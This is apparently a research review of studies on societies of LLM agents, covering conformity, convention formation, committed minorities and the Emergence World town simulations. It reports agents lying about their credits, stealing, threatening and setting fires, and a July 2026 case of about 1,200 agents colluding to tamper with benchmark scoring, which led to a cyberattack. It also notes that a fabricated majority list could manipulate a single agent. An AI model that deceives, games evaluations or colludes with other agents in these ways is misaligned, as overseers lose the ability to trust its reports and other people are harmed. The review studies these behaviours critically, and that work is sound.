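Two 2026 models in Itkin's test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, use step-by-step reasoning and detected even slight majorities without error at every list length. For such models, list length may no longer limit the size of a group that can agree. This is still a prediction, because Itkin measured single answers and calculated what a group would do.

Direct simulations exist for some slightly older models. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two versions of Qwen3, with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. They replaced the meaningless letters with 100 pairs of real positions, from cats and dogs to gun control. Models have preferences about many of these, so the rule needs another term:

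P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The model's bias, h, acts like extra support for one side. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent that sees an evenly divided group picks the favoured position 60% of the time. This extended rule fitted almost all combinations of model and topic. Agents therefore also follow the majority when the options have meaning, and the study found that more advanced models still follow it more closely.

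Models also conform to a group when one answer is plainly right. Dolan describes a study by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia that repeated Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. Models that were always right on their own began to give the wrong answer when told in the prompt that a group had chosen it. They did so more often when the group was described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots".

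Groups that can exchange messages may do better. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that discussed mathematics questions and political statements over repeated rounds. The agents started out indifferent and became more convinced as they interacted, and a model borrowed from magnetism again predicted how their opinions would develop. Discussion made the groups more accurate on the mathematics questions because agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. In the Asch experiment, the supposed group unanimously gave the wrong answer, so no other agent could exert influence toward the correct one.

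## Where do group biases come from, and when can a minority overturn a convention?

In the two-letter version of the naming game, Q and M earned the same points, yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 70B that Ashery and colleagues ran settled on M. Groups that settle on one of several equivalent options more often than chance would predict have a collective bias. Here, a copy with an empty memory picked M only 50.8% of the time. The group's preference came from how copies reacted to their first few games, and the same reactions affect how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention later.

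### The first three choices

Ashery and colleagues measured how a single Llama 3.1 copy chose at each stage. In 10,000 first choices, it picked M 5,079 times. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time.

After one game, a copy can have four different memories. A copy that had played Q and seen M chose M next 95.1% of the time, while one that had played M and seen Q chose M 0.5% of the time. After a match on Q the figure was 0.3%, and after a match on M it was 99.0%. If first choices are even, the four memories are equally common, and the average chance of choosing M is

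(0.951 + 0.005 + 0.003 + 0.990) / 4 = 0.487.

This is still too close to even to count as a bias.

By the third choice there are sixteen possible memories, but only eight are common, because a copy nearly always keeps its letter after a match and switches after a mismatch. These eight form four pairs that are identical except that Q and M have changed places:

| Memory | Chooses M | Same memory with letters swapped | Chooses Q |
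|---|---|---|---|
| Played M and saw Q, then played Q and saw M | 84.8% | Played Q and saw M, then played M and saw Q | 45.1% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q and saw M | 93.6% | Matched on M, then played M and saw Q | 84.1% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | Matched on Q twice | 98.9% |
| Played Q and saw M, then matched on M | 100% | Played M and saw Q, then matched on Q | 99.6% |

The percentage for M is higher in every row, whereas the two percentages would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Averaged over all eight memories, the chance of choosing M is 56.3%. Nearly four fifths of the excess over 50% comes from the top row, where the copy has tried each letter once and failed both times. A copy that started with M usually goes back to M, while one that started with Q goes back to Q less than half the time. Why the model treats the two letters differently is unknown.

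### How a lean becomes a convention

When 56.3% of choices are M, two copies match on M 32% of the time and on Q 19% of the time, compared with 25% each if choices were evenly split. Copies almost always repeat a letter that has just produced a match, so the extra matches on M lead more copies to play M, and their partners then see M more often. Ashery and colleagues consider the 56.3% a cautious estimate, because a copy making its third choice may meet a partner that has played more games, and experienced copies favour M more strongly.

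Groups of Llama 3 70B also chose M in all 40 runs, although single copies had leaned very slightly towards Q on their first choice. Llama 2 groups chose M in 36 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups split 26 to 14, but a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so the evidence of a bias in Claude is weak. The strength of the bias also depended on the options. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs, but chose F over J in only 24, which is close to chance.

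A model doesn't need chatbot training to develop such a bias. Ashery and colleagues repeated the measurements on the version of Llama 3.1 without this training, using two random strings of characters as names. The model picked one string 50.6% of the time on its first choice and 63% of the time on its second. It favored that string on the second choice after every possible first game, even when both players had chosen the other string.

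### Are the individual copies unbiased?

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli restate that collective bias appears even when individual agents test as unbiased in isolation. This is true when the test asks a copy for one choice and gives it no history. But every percentage in the table above describes a single copy, and a researcher can measure it by writing an invented history into the prompt, without running a group. Someone who is equally happy to start with tea or coffee may still give up on tea after one bad cup but forgive several bad coffees, and asking only for their first order would not reveal this.

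Flint and colleagues in effect carried out this fuller test when they recorded each model's response to every possible history. From these records alone, they could calculate which word very large groups would settle on. The claim that individuals are unbiased is therefore too strong, because individuals whose first choices are unbiased can still respond to experience in a biased way.

The prediction still requires a model of the interaction, because how often each history occurs depends on what the rest of the group has been choosing. At the second choice, Llama 3.1 slightly favored Q, so anyone who stopped measuring there would have predicted the wrong letter.

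Flint and colleagues found that interaction could strengthen an initial preference, create one or reverse it. In groups of 24 copies of either Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o, interaction strengthened the copies' initial preference between "American" and "Mexican". Copies started out neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African". Copies initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups favoured "gay", although with Llama this reversal appeared only in groups of six or more. Initial preferences also poorly predicted differences between models. All four models had nearly the same initial tendency for "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

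Even a full record of a copy's responses may not be enough to predict which convention a group will adopt without knowing which agents will meet. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same measured responses but placed the agents on networks, where each could play only with its neighbours. In groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he", "she" won every run when any two agents could meet, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Such reversals were rare, as 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement had the same usual winner on every network.

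### Luck in small groups, bias in large ones

A weak bias may be invisible in a small group. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026), copies of GPT-4o named an object either "dog" or "cat", with no points for agreeing. The winning name varied from run to run in groups of 8 but was consistently "cat" in groups of 800.

Tanaka explains this with a simple model in which each agent has a probability of saying each word, and a listener moves a fraction α of the way towards the word it hears. If x is the listener's probability of saying "cat", hearing "cat" changes it to (1 − α)x + α. Suppose the speaker and listener are both undecided, so x is 0.5, and α is 0.2. The speaker still has to say one word. If it happens to say "cat", the listener's probability rises to 0.6, making the listener more likely to pass "cat" on, even though the speaker had no preference. If the speaker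 could send its probability instead of a single word, the listener would stay at 0.5.

That one accident raises the average probability of "cat" by 1.25 percentage points in a group of 8, but by only about a hundredth of a point in a group of 800. Most such accidents in the larger group cancel out, but a small bias doesn't, because it pushes in the same direction every time. Flint and colleagues saw the same change with rewards. As groups of GPT-4o grew, the share of runs won by "African" over "White" rose from 63% to 100%. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

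### How many stubborn agents does it take?

To test how firmly a group holds a convention, Ashery and colleagues filled every copy's memory with successful games on one letter. They then introduced a committed minority that always played the other letter. The convention counted as overturned once 95% of the games over three rounds were successful again, and for most models this had to happen within 30 rounds. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that achieves this.

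| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The Llama 3 row is not strictly comparable with the others, because the Llama 3 copies remembered three games instead of five and the researchers ran each test three times instead of ten. The 67% for Llama 2 is a majority.

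Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one, because groups that start without a convention prefer M. In all three Llama models, M was also harder to overturn. The unequal responses to the two letters can explain both the preference and the resistance. A committed agent causes its partners to fail, and a convention survives if they return to it afterwards. Llama 3.1 copies that had matched and then failed with the same letter gave up M less often than Q, so M loses fewer supporters from the same amount of disruption. The researchers compare each convention to a valley that the group rolls into, and M's valley is wider and deeper. Claude's groups, which had only a weak preference for M, gave up both letters equally easily.

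Llama 3.1's groups switched from Q to M without any committed agents, even when every copy remembered only successful games with Q. The researchers had imposed this agreement on Q, which none of the 40 groups that started with empty memories had reached. Passaro and colleagues found similar cases in groups of 10,000 Llama agents that started out agreed on "her" or "short". They treat a critical mass of zero as the absence of a convention. That seems the right way to read the zero in the table, because Q was never a stable convention for Llama 3.1 that a minority could overturn.

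### Is there a human threshold of 25%?

In a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola, Baronchelli and others, groups of people changed their convention once about 25% of members were committed to an alternative. In mathematical models, the threshold is between 10% and 40%, depending on the assumptions. In accounts of real social change, it varies more widely, from 0.3% for some linguistic and political changes to 30–40% for women in corporate leadership.

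The 25% figure for humans isn't a constant either, and applies to particular groups of people playing a particular game. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Andreoni and others in 2021, which showed that measurable features of a group predict its tipping point.

In their reply to critics, Flint Ashery and colleagues describe the committed-minority results as "matching predictions from human experiments and theoretical models". The results match in that a tipping point exists, but only Claude's, at 21%, is close to the human figure. The Llama models' tipping points range from 2% to 67%.

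Even for one model, the critical mass depends on the pair of words and the direction of the switch. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured it for every pair among eight emotion words, using four open models. In large groups running on a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could move the group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. For another pair, the figures were 21% and 29%. In a third case, the group switched without any committed agents, and no number of them could make it switch back. The percentages for Q and M are therefore only one sample from a wide range.

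A committed minority that is too small to change a group's convention directly can sometimes do so in two steps. In groups running on a Qwen model, directly replacing one word with another took a committed minority of 17%. A minority of 14% succeeded by first promoting a third word, which unsettled the group, and then switching to the word it wanted. If the minority switched too late, the group settled on the third word instead. Only a few two-step routes, fewer than 10%, needed less total commitment than the direct one. Adding a third option that nobody promotes can also lower or raise the threshold.

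The position of the committed agents can matter more than their number. Passaro and colleagues placed 10,000 agents on a network where most had a few neighbours and a small number, called hubs, had dozens. The median critical mass over all models and words was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours. Hubs play far more games, so a committed agent there disrupts far more partners. The groups Ashery and colleagues tested had no hubs, because any two copies could meet.

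With random placement, three of the four models' conventions were generally easier to overturn on networks than in groups where everyone could meet. When each agent had only four neighbours, the median critical mass fell from 29% to 13% for Phi-4's preferred words but rose from 24% to 31% for Llama's.

### Three influencers and a tax

*Project Sid* includes two experiments in which a few agents tried to influence many others, in a much richer setting than a choice between two letters. In one, 25 agents lived in a Minecraft village under a constitution that required them to put 20% of their belongings in a community chest at regular intervals. Three more agents, the influencers, argued for either lower or higher taxes. Another agent, the election manager, ran the vote remotely.

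Each run lasted 20 minutes and had ten tax seasons. After 5 minutes the agents gave their opinions of the constitution, and a minute later the election manager turned these into amendments. The 25 villagers voted at 7 minutes, and everyone received the amended constitution at 10 minutes. *Project Sid* reports that villagers paid about 20% before the vote. In a run with influencers who opposed taxes, the vote cut the tax rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. Payments rose when the influencers favoured taxes.

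Altera also ran a control in which the agents gave feedback but the constitution was held fixed. Payments then stayed constant, so villagers had paid less because the law changed, not because of the influencers' talk alone. In a village without the social, goal-setting and grounding modules, payments rose after the vote whichever side the influencers took.

It is less clear how the influencers changed the law. *Project Sid* says they swayed the villagers' feedback and votes, and the contrast between the two kinds of influencer supports this. But the influencers also gave feedback, and the election manager's prompt called for amendments reflecting every opinion. One influencer was described as believing that 20% was far too high and that the rate should be "around 5-10%", the same range that became law. The figure could have gone straight from Altera's prompt to the influencer's feedback and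 then into an amendment, without the influencer persuading anyone to propose it. The villagers still had to vote for it, but when giving feedback they had been asked what should change and what limited them. A run without influencers would show how the villagers voted on their own, but *Project Sid* doesn't report one.

The three influencers made up 11% of the 28 agents in the village, but they weren't a critical mass in the naming game's sense. In that game, the players of Q and M changed letters because their partners did. The villagers followed a written rule without needing to see what others paid, and a formal vote replaced that rule all at once.

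### Twenty missionaries

The other experiment was the 500-agent run with 20 zealous priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The priests all started in one town, and the religion appeared to spread steadily to other towns for more than two hours without levelling off.

*Project Sid* counted an agent as a direct convert as soon as it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent that told a priest to stop talking about the Spaghetti Monster would have counted as a direct convert, and one that wanted spaghetti for dinner would have counted as an indirect one. Agents could move up this scale but never down, so the number of converts could not fall even if everyone lost interest. The results show that the vocabulary of 20 persistent priests reached many other agents. To show conversion,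 Altera would have had to check whether agents kept practising the religion, or preached it themselves, after the priests had moved on.

Topics that nobody had assigned also spread in this run. Agents in the town of Woodhaven talked a lot about ecology, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. Local conversation may have caused the difference, but so could two other factors. Each town had its own mix of randomly generated personalities, and every agent's starting memories included the fact that Woodhaven lay in a forest.

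### When conformity overrides a preference

A group can also settle on a position that its members would normally reject. De Marzo and colleagues showed this in the experiments where agents saw a list of everyone else's opinions and then stated their own. In one test, 50 copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly divided always moved towards the first position. When 90% of the agents started with the second, nearly every group stayed there. When the second started with a smaller majority, some groups settled on the first position and others on the second. When the same model chose between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups always returned to renewable energy, however many agents had started with fossil fuels.

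Whether a group can get stuck depends on the balance between the majority force β and the model's own bias h. De Marzo and colleagues borrow the condition from the physics of magnets. A group can remain on the side its members don't favour only if β is greater than 1 and the size of h is less than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. A model with h = 0.1 is below the limit. If more than about 60% of its copies start on the other side, the majority grows until around 96% hold the position that the model disfavours. A model with h = 0.3 is above the limit, and its groups always come back.

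By this condition, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the 100 pairs of positions for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers checked 20 pairs per model by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and the formula correctly predicted which groups would stay there and which would return to the favoured side. Changing the wording of the prompt altered β and h enough to change whether some pairs met the condition, so the exact percentages depend on the prompt.

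A temporary minority can have a lasting effect on a group's opinion. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary copies of Gemma that favoured gender self-identification. The ordinary agents changed sides and stayed there after the stubborn ones left. They had no memory of earlier rounds, but the list of current opinions was enough to preserve the change. For renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues report that for some pairs, fewer than 10% were enough to tip a group. They calculate this percentage relative to the number of ordinary agents, so 35 stubborn agents and 50 ordinary ones give 70%. Ashery and colleagues use the share of the whole group, which would be 41%.

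De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups collectively misaligned, and conclude that aligning each agent does not guarantee an aligned group. In their experiments, "misaligned" means opposed to the position the same group would reach from an even start. Some of the pairs, such as pizza and pasta, are matters of taste, so a group on the wrong side harms nobody. The agents also only had to name a position, not argue for it or act on it. The results show that testing one agent alone can fail to predict what it will say when it sees a large majority on the other side. De Marzo and colleagues also point out that an attacker wouldn't need a real group, because a made-up list of opinions would have the same effect on a single agent.

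Passaro and colleagues mention a case of collective misbehaviour from July 2026. About 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. These agents could exchange plans and files and act on them, so the kind of conformity De Marzo measured is only one of several possible explanations for their behaviour.

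## How much does the choice of model decide what the society becomes?

The choice of model could decide which word a group settled on in the naming game, and it may decide whether a group survives when its agents have more to do than pick a word. The company Emergence AI gave five simulated towns the same ten residents, jobs and laws, and ran four of the towns on one model each. The residents of one town passed laws for 15 days and committed no crimes, while those of another all died within four days.

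### Generous and selfish populations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had already found a similar divide in a much simpler setting. Their agents played the Donor Game, in which one player decides how much to give another, and the recipient gains more than the donor loses. If the donor loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 2, an agent that gives once and receives once gains 1 unit overall, while an agent that receives once and never gives gains 2. Generosity can therefore last only if agents prefer to give to those who have given to others, which is called indirect reciprocity.

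Over successive generations, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reliably became cooperative, especially when agents could spend their own resources to punish each other. GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to give, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents became only slightly more generous. Each population used a single model, but Vallinder and Hughes expected mixed populations to be far more common in practice.

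### Ten jobs in five towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at Emergence AI, 2026) describes a much richer simulation that included a mixed population. Each town had more than 40 locations and followed New York's time and weather. Its ten residents had names, personalities and assigned roles, such as Flora the resource strategist, Anchor the conflict mediator, Blackbox the intelligence specialist and Kade the risk researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini each drove all ten residents of one town. In a fifth, mixed town, Gemini and Grok drove three residents each, and Claude and GPT-5-mini drove two each.

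Since the roles were assigned, the study can't show that occupations emerge. But every town had the same roles, so the roles can't explain why the towns turned out differently.

Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on grants. It could also steal up to ten credits at a time. Agents also had to maintain their "influence". They could gain it by writing blog posts or getting laws passed, but the prompt also listed punching and intimidating others as options. The same prompt described violence as criminal and theft as illegal. Agents could also set fire to buildings, using a tool whose description called arson an extreme criminal act.

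The agents had a constitution they could amend. A proposal passed once 70% of all agents supported it, and the proposer's support counted automatically.

| Town | Alive at the end | Violations per 100 actions | Voting | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
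| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | Few proposals, high approval | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | Some proposals, no votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | About 1.4 | Many votes, close to 55% in favour | 15 |

The rate for the mixed town comes from the paper's counts for each model's agents, which total 237 violations in roughly 16,700 actions. Emergence AI's launch post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, reports 683 crimes in the Gemini town, 183 in Grok's, 2 in GPT-5-mini's and 352 in the mixed town. The paper does not explain the gap between 237 and 352. Different definitions would not easily explain it, because the 237 violations include at least one threat, and the paper's definition of a crime excludes threats. The paper also gives Flora's arson count as 28 in one place and 56 in another. The exact counts are therefore unreliable, but these discrepancies are too small to change the contrast between Claude's town and Gemini's.

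The Claude town's 98% approval rate is well above the 85% at which Akkil and colleagues start to call voting a rubber stamp. The voting rules probably exaggerated the agreement. A proposal passed as soon as it had six votes besides the proposer's. The agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, so voting often closed before everyone had taken part, and some opponents may have been too late to vote. But opponents could also have voted early, and only about 7 of the 332 votes were against. The agents agreed this often even though their prompt told them not to vote for everything.

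All the residents of the Gemini town also survived, but they kept attacking each other and burning buildings until the end. They also invented elaborate shared stories that had no basis in the simulation.

GPT-5-mini's low crime rate is weak evidence about its character, because its agents did very little. They made 12 public posts, compared with 249 in the Claude town, and never voted. According to Emergence AI, they failed to do what was necessary to survive and died within seven days. Akkil and colleagues label this town "dysfunction" and Grok's "collapse", although both lost all their residents.

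### Different occupations, one character

Each one-model town had a recognizable character, even though its residents had ten different occupations. Blackbox's role description included the advice "Take what you can", and Anchor's recommended physical confrontations, but in the Claude town neither attacked or robbed anyone in 15 days.

In the Grok town, the same two characters fought within hours. At 18:25 on the first day, Blackbox punched Anchor, who immediately punched back. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and then stole Anchor's credits. By the end of the day, five of the ten residents had broken the rules. Whether anyone fought at all depended on the model, though the characters' descriptions may have influenced who fought first.

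Agents in the same town still differed in what they worked on. On the Claude town's first day, Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents, Anchor proposed requiring all public research claims to be testable, and Anvil, whose job was to improve the town's systems, proposed reputation scores. Flora's proposal was taken almost directly from the role description, which suggested taxes and penalties. The agents specialized as their prompts directed, then approved nearly all of each other's proposals.

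The agents also became unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one agent has everything. It began at 0, because every agent started with three credits, and rose to 0.48 in the Claude town and 0.51 in the Gemini town by the end. Copies of one model can end up in very different economic positions, though the coefficient doesn't show whether this changed how they behaved.

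The mixed town provides the clearest evidence that copies of one model can behave differently in the same surroundings. Of its three Gemini agents, Flora committed 114 violations, Mira 102 and Anchor 3. Anchor took far fewer actions than the others, only about 500, but its violation rate was also the lowest, at 0.6% of actions compared with 3.1% for Mira and 7.8% for Flora. Anchor was the most peaceful of the three even though its description recommended physical confrontations. A town's average can therefore hide large differences between its residents, and their job descriptions don't reliably predict those differences.

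A town's character also depends on which behaviour one counts. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search all the towns' logs for deception, then checked each suspected lie against the record of credits and votes. The Claude town had the most confirmed cases, with 18, followed by the mixed town with 12, Gemini's with 5, Grok's with 4 and GPT-5-mini's with none. In a typical case from the Claude town, an agent said it had no credits left and would soon shut down, and asked for a credit, although the ledger showed it still had some.

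These counts include repeats. If an agent sent the same plea to five others, it counted as five cases. All the suspected lies in the Claude town came from about six episodes, and 11 of those lies came from experiments that the agents had openly declared. The Claude town also lasted nearly four times as long as Grok's, so the two had about the same number of confirmed lies per day. The Claude town had no violence or theft, but its agents clearly still did some things wrong.

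In the Grok town, agents often offered to break the rules together without following through. They offered to trade something for a vote about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two completed vote trades, one of which the recipient later refunded, and no completed bribes.

### The same model among different neighbours

Grok's agents broke the rules far less often in the mixed town, in 0.4% of their actions compared with 4.6% in their own town. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, while GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.4% to 0.5% and Claude's from zero to 0.04%.

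Claude's small increase, which attracted the most attention, consists of three acts by one agent, Kade, against another, Flora. By the tenth day Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora, listing these fires, and then stole Flora's credits twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none.

Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and argue that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the population around it. Emergence AI goes further, suggesting that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. But someone who never threatens anyone in a quiet village may still threaten an arsonist who burned down their house twice, without having learned anything new or changed their values. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so we can't tell from Kade's behavior there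 how Claude responds to arson.

The researchers could have tested whether Kade's behaviour was drift or retaliation by moving it, with its memories, to a peaceful town afterwards. If it kept stealing there, it would have picked up a new habit, but if it stopped, a fixed disposition to retaliate would explain its behaviour better. They could also have added one scripted arsonist to the Claude town and seen whether its residents reacted as Kade did.

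Grok's change is much larger, but the comparison behind it is not quite fair, because the 4.6% rate covers all ten roles and the 0.4% rate covers only the three that Grok had in the mixed town. Two of the three characters in the Grok town's opening fight, Anchor and Flora, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. The third, Blackbox, still ran on Grok and committed 9 of the Grok agents' 10 violations there. Comparing only the three roles that Grok had in both towns would show how much of the drop came from the agents' neighbours and how much from their jobs.

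The paper's explanations are also inconsistent. It attributes Grok's improvement to a surrounding "low-violation majority", but elsewhere describes the Claude agents as living among a "high-violation majority". The first description fits the figures better, since Flora and Mira committed 91% of the mixed town's violations and most residents rarely broke the rules.

The mixed town had 237 violations, compared with about 385 expected if each model's agents had taken the same number of actions but broken the rules at the rate of their model's own town. The larger change was a drop in violations among Grok's agents, so it is incomplete to say that bad company corrupted good agents. Claude's agents told none of the confirmed lies in the mixed town, which doesn't fit that explanation either, but with only two such agents, this could easily be chance.

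The mixed town had two agents on Claude and three on Gemini. Neither model's own town lost anyone, so by the same reasoning five residents should have survived, but only three did. By Emergence AI's own account, crime in the mixed town levelled off when seven of the ten residents had died. The deaths could be a simpler explanation for this than the one Akkil and colleagues suggest, which is that the population may have developed some restraint.

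The same weights produced different conduct in different company, which suggests that weights alone don't determine how an agent treats others. Testing a model only among its own copies can therefore miss how it will act elsewhere. The weights still mattered a great deal. In the mixed town, Gemini's agents broke the rules about a hundred times as often as Claude's. The difference was also large between agents with the same job. Kade, a risk researcher, broke the rules in 3.6% of actions when driven by Grok in the Grok town, but in only 0.07% when driven by Claude in the mixed town. Even completely fixed values could lead a model to act differently in different company, if those values include responses to how others behave.

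The two Claude agents also kept some distinctive habits in the mixed town. They had different jobs, but both took up research, which the prompt described to all residents as the town's richest calling. On the twelfth day, Lovely published a statistical analysis of the residents' aggression and scientific output, with four predictions to check later and citations to earlier papers by residents, including one by Kade. Lovely also laid 47 bricks for a monument to the agents that had died. Differences between models persisted in El Kandoussi's mixed group chats too.

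### One town per model

Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the town several times and report that the general outcome was consistent, but they give figures for only one run of each. Each town, like each Sid village, counts as one observation, so the published comparison has five observations. If the repeated runs were alike, the broad differences between the towns are probably not due to chance. Chance could still explain smaller changes, such as GPT-5-mini's rise from 0.4% to 0.5%, which depends on a handful of acts.

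The models also differed in ability. The researchers chose cheaper ones because a 15-day simulation is expensive, and they warn against treating the results as a ranking of the companies' best models. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and Grok ran in a version without step-by-step reasoning. The GPT-5-mini residents may have died because they couldn't keep track of their energy, in which case their deaths wouldn't be evidence of how they were inclined to treat each other.

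Each agent's prompt named the model that powered it, so the prompts differed slightly between models, even though the study describes the model as the only variable. Grok's agents read that they were running on Grok, and may have acted partly on what the model had learned about Grok's reputation. A town of Claude agents whose prompts named Grok would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the name.

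Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) says the researchers think the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. This doesn't fit the Grok town, where the fighting began on the first day. A more likely cause there is the incentives to punch and steal, which existed from the start, together with whatever made Grok respond to them when Claude did not.

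Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as a largely stable democratic society with zero crime. A newsletter by aigovernancelead, *Emergence World*, called the experiment a genuine advance in testing groups of agents over long periods, but cautioned about the small population, the effects of chance, the designed tools and incentives, and the lack of an independent audit.

An audit would be useful because Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Journal du Net in *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026) that the company works on autonomous AI systems, mainly for businesses. Emergence AI concludes from the experiment that such systems need formally verified safety architectures, meaning safeguards whose correctness can be proved mathematically. But the study did not compare towns with and without these safeguards. The company also presents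 as a milestone the case of Mira, an agent that cast the deciding vote for its own removal, but it does not name the town, and all five towns had an agent called Mira.

The paper promises logs of the published runs, but the project's public repository, Emergence AI's *Emergence World* (2026), listed the complete record of the agents' actions as not yet released. With that record, outsiders could count the crimes themselves and compare the same characters across towns.

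A second season began on 29 June 2026. Nitta told Journal du Net that it keeps the characters and their roles, adds the models Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and introduces unexpected "black swan" events. According to the repository, larger models were also planned, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4. If the residents of a GPT 5.4 town stayed alive and voted, the first town's failure would look like a limit of the small model rather than a trait of OpenAI's models in general.

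## How much of this behaviour comes from prompts and training data?

Emergence AI's towns turned out differently because they ran on different models, and models differ largely because of their training. The training text contains much about human societies, including many of the experiments that researchers now repeat with copies of a model. So copies may form a convention because the training text describes people doing so, or because their prompt came close to instructing them to. In some simulations, the published result would have appeared whatever the agents did.

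### Have the models read the experiment?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suggest that data leakage could explain the results of the naming-game experiments by Ashery and colleagues. Data leakage means that a model has already seen in training what a test is supposed to reveal. Researchers have published a lot about coordination games, so a copy of the model might have learned how such games end and play accordingly. An observer could not tell from the group's behaviour whether it had worked out a convention for itself or reproduced a known result.

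Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled anything in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and correctly recommended repeating a choice that had worked. They less reliably predicted that everyone would end up making the same choice.

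In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population. They asked each model five times, and every answer was one opponent. This matters because the models' advice suits two players but not a group. Suppose Ada and Ben match on F while Cleo and Dan match on J. If all four stick to the first letter that worked, the group stays divided. The simulated groups converged, so the copies must have given up letters that stopped working.

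This is a good answer to the idea that copies replay a remembered outcome, but a weaker one to the idea that they apply a remembered strategy. "Repeat what worked and switch when it fails" is common advice that a model could have learned from many sources, and copies of Llama 3.1 followed it almost exactly. If copies also slightly favour letters that have worked before, a group can converge. The agreement would still be emergent, because group-wide agreement is not any copy's goal. But we would learn little from it about language models in particular, since the agents in the original naming game also reach agreement, and they run on a few lines of code.

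Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code makes agents drop their other names after a match, which makes repeating the successful name trivial. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that the interesting question is how pairs that have agreed on different names ever reach a common one. The rule probably didn't cause the repetition, because the prompt gave agents the full list of letters to choose from and they still nearly always repeated the successful one.

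The objection explains collective bias less well. Knowing that coordination games end in agreement doesn't determine whether copies agree on Q or M, and different models settled on different words from the same pair. Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that a committed minority could not have overturned a convention if the copies had been following a script. That argument is less convincing, because a copy that switches after failures would adopt a committed minority's choice whether or not it had learned the habit from a textbook.

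Training can produce a bias even if no published experiment contains it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) attributes the naming game's outcomes in large groups to preferences that the agents inherited from training and amplified by shaping each other's memories. Above a certain size, groups that start alike always settle on the same word, so the paper questions whether the result is still a norm. Lewis's less demanding definition requires that an alternative would have worked as well. For some of these word pairs, the losing word would have been just as stable if a group had ever reached it.

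### Changing the rules of a familiar game

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a game with strange symbols would stop a model from recognizing it. They suggest inventing a new game, though it would also have to be worth studying. It is easier to keep the familiar game and change the payoffs until the well-known result is no longer advantageous.

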